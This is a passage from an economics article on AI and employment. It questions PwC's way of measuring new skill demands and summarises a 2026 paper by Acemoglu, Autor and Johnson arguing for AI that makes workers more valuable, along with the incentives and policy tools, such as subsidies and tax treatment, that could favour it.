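But PwC's method may have produced part of that difference. It counts a skill as new to an occupation if entry-level advertisements mentioned it more than ten times in 2025 and no more than five times in 2019. A skill is more likely to pass ten mentions when there are more advertisements, so growing occupations are more likely to seem to require new senior skills, even if the individual jobs haven't changed.

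If employers do want these skills from beginners, they face another difficulty, because people have usually learned to manage others by first doing a job where they weren't expected to manage anyone. PwC advises companies to redesign their training so that juniors develop such skills sooner, but again somebody has to pay for it.

### AI that makes workers' skills more valuable

In a February 2026 paper, "Building pro-worker artificial intelligence", Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson say they want more AI that makes people's skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Their examples include tools for teachers, patent examiners and electricians' assistants. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the paper at length.

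They argue that AI is usually better suited to helping experts, the way a stethoscope helps a doctor make a diagnosis, than to replacing them. A tool that helps an expert can be useful even if it sometimes fails, but one that works alone has to be almost flawless. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that made up figures, for example.

This argument gets weaker as AI becomes more reliable, because firms can safely leave more tasks to it. A tool can also make a skill more valuable without giving anyone practice at it. An experienced electrician might earn more with an AI that finds the right wiring diagram, while an assistant who is always given the diagram never learns to work out the wiring. Still, if the skill pays better, the assistant has more reason to learn it.

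The authors themselves worry that economic incentives and business habits favour AI that replaces people, and they want governments to change those incentives. They cite as one precedent a 2009 US law that rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. The share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. The authors also point out that the American tax code favours investment in machinery over investment in training, and suggest that the government could at least treat the two equally.

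Employers may have little incentive to buy a tool that makes their workers more valuable, because they may have to raise wages to keep those workers. Suppose one tool lets each technician do harder repairs worth an extra $20,000 a year. If competitors would now pay those technicians more, the firm might have to raise their wages by $15,000, leaving it with a gain of $5,000. Another tool takes over part of the technicians' work and saves $12,000 per technician, all of which the firm keeps. The firm will buy the second tool even though the first creates more value.

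A subsidy of a little over $7,000 per technician would change the firm's decision. But officials would have to work out which tools deserved it. They could easily check whether a hospital had electronic records, whereas almost any software company could claim that its product made workers more valuable. Equal tax treatment for training would avoid that difficulty, though firms would still pay to train people who might leave.
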